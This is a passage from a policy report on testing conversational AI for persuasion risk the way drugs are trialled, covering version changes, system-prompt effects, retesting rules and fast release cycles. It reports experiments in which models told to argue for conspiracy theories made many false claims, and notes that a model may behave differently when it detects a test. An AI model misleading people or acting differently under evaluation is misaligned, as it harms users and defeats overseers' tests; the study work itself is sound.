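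A second option is to test whether persuasion works in a helpful direction. Costello and colleagues found that the model without safeguards could lower belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points and raise it by 13.6, so a trial that only corrected false beliefs would have given a good estimate of the model's power to mislead. This didn't hold for behaviour, because arguments against the theories had a much larger effect than arguments for them when participants wrote mock social media posts.

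The most useful alternative is to test protective changes. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that flatters less, discloses sponsorship or has no memory. The others would keep the product they would have used anyway, so the trial wouldn't add to anyone's exposure. If the safer version reduced harm, the size of the reduction would show how much harm the original feature caused.

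Suppose 5% of users make a bad purchase on the ordinary chatbot's advice within three months, and the safer version reduces this to 4%. Detecting the difference would take about 6,700 people per group. Researchers would not need to instruct the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and the purchases would be real.

Researchers can't use this design to learn what a new model will do before anyone has used it. Once they know a safeguard works, they should also give it to the control group, even if that happens after a month and they then learn less about harms that take a year to appear.

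## Is the model tested the one people meet?

Volunteers accept the risks of a trial so that researchers can learn about a product, but the product may change after the trial. Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same amount of the same substance, whereas a developer can retrain the model behind a chatbot, rewrite its instructions or give it a memory without changing the chatbot's name. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such changes can turn a model that would pass a persuasion test into one that would fail.

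### Two versions of GPT-4o

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The design was much the same as in the later experiments with debaters. The first (29,560 people) compared models of very different sizes, the second (27,605) tested training meant to make models more persuasive, and the third (19,812) compared leading models. Together they covered 19 models and 707 issues.

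Model size had a modest effect on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Among models that companies had already trained for conversation in their own ways, the same increase added only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Personalisation (giving the model information about the participant) added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

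Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text, mattered more than scale. The researchers tested OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which outside estimates put at the same size. In a direct comparison, the later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computing to add 3.2 points. Relative to the control group, the August version shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March version by 11.8. A regulator with a 10-point limit would have passed the August version and stopped the March one, although both were called GPT-4o.

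The researchers also had a model with web access check 466,769 of the claims made in these conversations. It rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March version of GPT-4o |
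| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average shift was 9.4 points and an average of 16% of claims were inaccurate.

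The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims, since AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more of them. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. A regulator therefore can't replace a persuasion test with a cheaper accuracy test. As the last row of the table shows, a developer can make a model more accurate without changing its influence on people.

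### A small model that matches a large one

One of the open models was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. After ordinary training for conversation, it shifted opinions by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, which matched or exceeded that of the August version of GPT-4o.

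The second model was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so the small model had help from a large one, which makes this result less alarming. But Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that texts from a retrained model of the same small size shifted attitudes more than texts from GPT-4, although they did not test that difference directly.

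If a regulator blocked a large model for being too persuasive, someone could still download a small one and alter it until it was about as persuasive. A trial of the small model as released would have underestimated how persuasive it could become, since the altered version had about one and a half times the effect of the released one. Trials of downloadable models should therefore include a version that researchers have deliberately made more persuasive.

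### The same model under different instructions

Instructions can matter as much as training. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model was allowed to invent evidence in three experiments, but had to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other. The table shows the results when the model was told to argue for the theory.

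| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

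The truthfulness instruction cut the harmful effect of standard GPT-4o by more than 60%, partly because the model didn't always argue for the theory as told. In the roughly 15% of conversations where it didn't, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect. The instruction did little damage to the helpful use. When arguing against a theory, the model lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

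The comparison between the standard and truthful versions is weaker than a randomised one, because the researchers recruited separately for each experiment. Participants averaged 59 years old in the standard experiment and 48 in the truthful one. Age did not predict how far people changed their minds, so the age difference probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as the other three new models, but it argued against the theory in most conversations. Developers can evidently build such resistance into a model. GPT-4o's protection came from a truthfulness instruction, a few sentences in the system prompt that any company writing its own prompt can leave out. A trial of GPT-4o with that instruction would provide little evidence of how GPT-4o behaves without it.

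An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, reports two experiments with seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The models argued about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. Some were told simply to persuade, and others were told to use facts and evidence, an instruction that had worked well in the British experiments.

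In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction, winning over an extra 20.4% of participants compared with a control group. With the information instruction, it was the least persuasive, at 11.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4% to 20.3% and Grok 4 from 10.4% to 13.7%, while Gemini 3 fell from 15.9% to 13.6%. The gains for Claude and Grok could be due to chance. The information instruction also made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment, but it had made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in the British experiments, so even a result for one company's models may not apply to its next ones.

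With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something concrete, such as calling their state representative, which may explain the result. People changed their minds more in conversations with more of these appeals. But the researchers did not assign the appeals at random, so a model may have made them to people who already agreed.

### Model, instructions or product

A regulator that tested these models with a single instruction would have ranked GPT-5 first or last for persuasiveness, depending on the instruction. So a trial needs to test each model with several sets of instructions, including the most persuasive ones researchers know of. Testing five sets of instructions in politics, health and money, with 880 people for each combination of instructions and topic, would take 13,200 people, not counting the control groups.

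Testing the finished product removes the need to guess the model's instructions, which is one reason the AI Now Institute prefers to review applications. It also tests the model in the format people will use, which can affect how persuasive it is. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But product trials miss people who use the general model directly, so the reasonable compromise is to test that model under a range of instructions, then separately test any product that sells something or advises people on a decision that could badly hurt them.

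Neither kind of trial is completely reliable, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects a test.

### What drug regulators do about changes

Drug regulators let companies make some changes to an approved drug without a full new set of trials. In the United States, a company needs approval before it sells a drug made with a major manufacturing change, but it only has to notify the FDA of a moderate change and list minor ones in a yearly report. A company that turns an ordinary tablet into a slow-release one can usually rely on existing evidence about the active ingredient and add smaller studies of how the new form behaves in the body.

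The maker of a generic, a copy of an approved drug, doesn't have to repeat the original drug's large trials. It typically gives both versions to a few dozen volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts has to fall between 80% and 125%.

Persuasion can't be measured with a blood test, but researchers could compare an updated model's effect with the approved version's. Only the upper limit would matter, since a less persuasive model is not a safety problem. If the approved model shifted opinions by 10 points, the update would have to shift them by less than 12.5. Showing this would take about 450 people per version if the two were equally persuasive, under the assumptions used earlier for dose trials. The March version of GPT-4o would have failed when compared with the August version, because its effect was at least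 36% larger.

A retrained open model should count as a new product rather than the equivalent of a generic drug. A generic has the same active substance as the original, but retraining changes the model. Regulators could enforce this only if they could find someone responsible for the retrained model.

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that isn't on its label, which is called off-label use, but the company generally can't promote the drug for that purpose until the regulator approves it. A similar rule could let people ask a general chatbot about their pensions while requiring a new trial from any company that advertised the chatbot as a pension adviser. But chatbot users usually have nobody to judge whether such a use makes sense, as a doctor does for a patient.

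The following rules for retesting are illustrative, but each is based on an experiment described here or earlier.

| Change to an approved chatbot | Why it might matter | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves replies the same | No evidence that it would | Record it |
| Shorter, longer or faster replies | Shortening and slowing an AI's replies cut its effect by 4.2 points | Short comparison with the approved version |
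| Further training or a new underlying model | Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points | Short comparison in each subject, and a full trial if it fails |
| Removing a truthfulness instruction | The harmful effect was 11.9 points without one and 4.6 with one | New controlled tests |
| A commercial goal | Sponsored choices rose from 27% to 61% | New controlled tests of that product |
| Memory, or a feature that keeps people talking | Attachment to a chatbot grew over a month | New long trial |
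| Release in another country | Indian, British and American participants responded differently | Controlled tests with local participants |

Developers and regulators would sometimes disagree about which row applied. A company might see its new system prompt as only a change of tone, but the prompt could also make the chatbot pushier. The short comparison takes little enough effort to be the default in unclear cases.

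These rules also require the developer to keep the tested version unchanged. During Costello and colleagues' last experiment, Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same online address. The result for "Gemini 3 Pro" therefore combines two models, and a regulator running the trial could not have said which one had passed.

### Twelve weeks of testing

The month-long trial of relationship-seeking models and the eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion measured effects that a single conversation can't show. With an optimistic two weeks each for recruitment and analysis, the two studies would take 8 and 12 weeks in total.

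New models arrive much faster than that. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Segreto's *The Release Clock* puts the average gap between releases across seven developers at 38 days in 2023 and 8 days in the first half of 2026.

The gap between one company's comparable models is longer and matters more, because a trial of Claude doesn't have to finish before OpenAI's next release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If the 8-week study of Opus 5 had begun on its release day, the results would have come on 18 September, four days before Opus 5.5. The 12-week study would have ended on 16 October, more than three weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

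Users also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) cites data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. If a model's share of use halves every six weeks, a quarter of its original share is left at the end of a 12-week study. Vercel's customers are software teams, who can switch models more easily than most people, but users of a chatbot app may have less choice about when they switch, since its developer can change the model for everyone at once.

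The US government gets voluntary access to a model for up to 30 days. A four-week study would leave at most two days for recruitment and analysis. An experiment with one conversation per person could fit if the participants and questions were ready when access began.

Academic research takes longer still. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data from December 2024 to May 2025, and *Science* published the results on 4 December 2025. The four-developer comparison began its first experiment in August 2025, but newer models soon overtook the ones it tested, and the researchers ran another in early November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month, too late to be included. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for a journal to publish its results, but it would still have to choose its models, write its questions and get ethical approval.

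### Making trials faster

Much of this preparation can happen before a model exists. Akbulut and colleagues have published their protocols and materials, and the software they used is also public, so other researchers could run the same test on each new version. That saves time and makes the results easier to compare.

A standing panel would shorten recruitment. Its members would agree in advance to take part in several trials, and researchers would already have the members' starting opinions. With 20,000 members, 2,640 people in each trial (880 each for the new model, the old model and a neutral chat) and a trial every 19 days, each member would take part about once every five months.

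However, a panel member who has learned in two debriefings that a chatbot was misleading them will probably be more suspicious the third time, and the trial would then underestimate the effect on ordinary users. Researchers could limit each person to a few trials and include some newcomers in every one. If the chatbot affected newcomers more than returning members, the researchers would need to replace the panel.

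Sharing a control group between models reduces the number of people needed. Testing four models separately, with 880 people per model and 880 in each control group, takes 7,040 people. Using one control group of 880 for all four reduces this to 4,400. Because every comparison depends on the control group, making it larger than the model groups reduces the total further. With 1,320 people in the control group and 660 per model, the same precision takes 3,960 people. Voelkel, Willer and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach to test 25 ways of reducing partisan hostility and support for undemocratic behaviour in a single experiment. However, an unrepresentative control group distorts all the results in the same direction.

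Medical researchers also run platform trials, in which they can add and drop treatments while the trial continues. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, hospitals randomly assigned Covid patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. The trial began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers could then add other drugs without setting up a new trial for each one.

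A platform trial for persuasion would have one protocol, one set of questions and one control group, to which researchers would keep adding people throughout the trial. When a developer submitted a model, software would start assigning some new participants to it. Researchers would stop testing the model once they had a clear answer or the developer had withdrawn it from use. They should compare each model's participants only with people who joined the control group in the same period, because opinions on subjects such as the minimum wage can change during an election campaign. They would also have to replace questions that events had settled.

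This design would have helped in the four-developer comparison. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in November, on different people and partly with different arguments, so they couldn't cleanly measure how much more persuasive the newer model was. A platform could have run both models at the same time for a few weeks.

Testing only large changes would save the most time, but it is hard to know in advance which changes are large. Neither a model's size nor its version number is a good guide. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much computing to train. General capability, which Google gave as its reason for not reassessing Gemini 3.8 Flash, is not a safe guide either. Better post-training could make a model more persuasive without making it better at mathematics or programming.

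It would be safer to give every update the short comparison, with about 450 people per version, and reserve the full trial for those that fail. With a panel ready, this could fit within the 30 days. At that sample size, one in five harmless updates would fail by chance and go through an unnecessary full trial. Larger groups would reduce that number.

Developers have to compare each update with the last version that went through a full trial. If they could compare it with the version just before it instead, a model could become 25% more persuasive each time and still pass. Five such updates would turn a 5-point effect into one of more than 15 points.

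Long trials still wouldn't fit between releases, but their results could remain useful after the tested model was replaced. If a three-month trial found that a model did no detectable harm, and its successor then passed the short comparison, a regulator would have some reason to apply the result to the successor. That reason is weaker for harms that build up over time, because two models can be equally persuasive in one conversation but differ in how attached people become to them after a month. For those harms, a regulator would have to start a new long trial regularly, perhaps once a year, even if every update had passed the short comparison.
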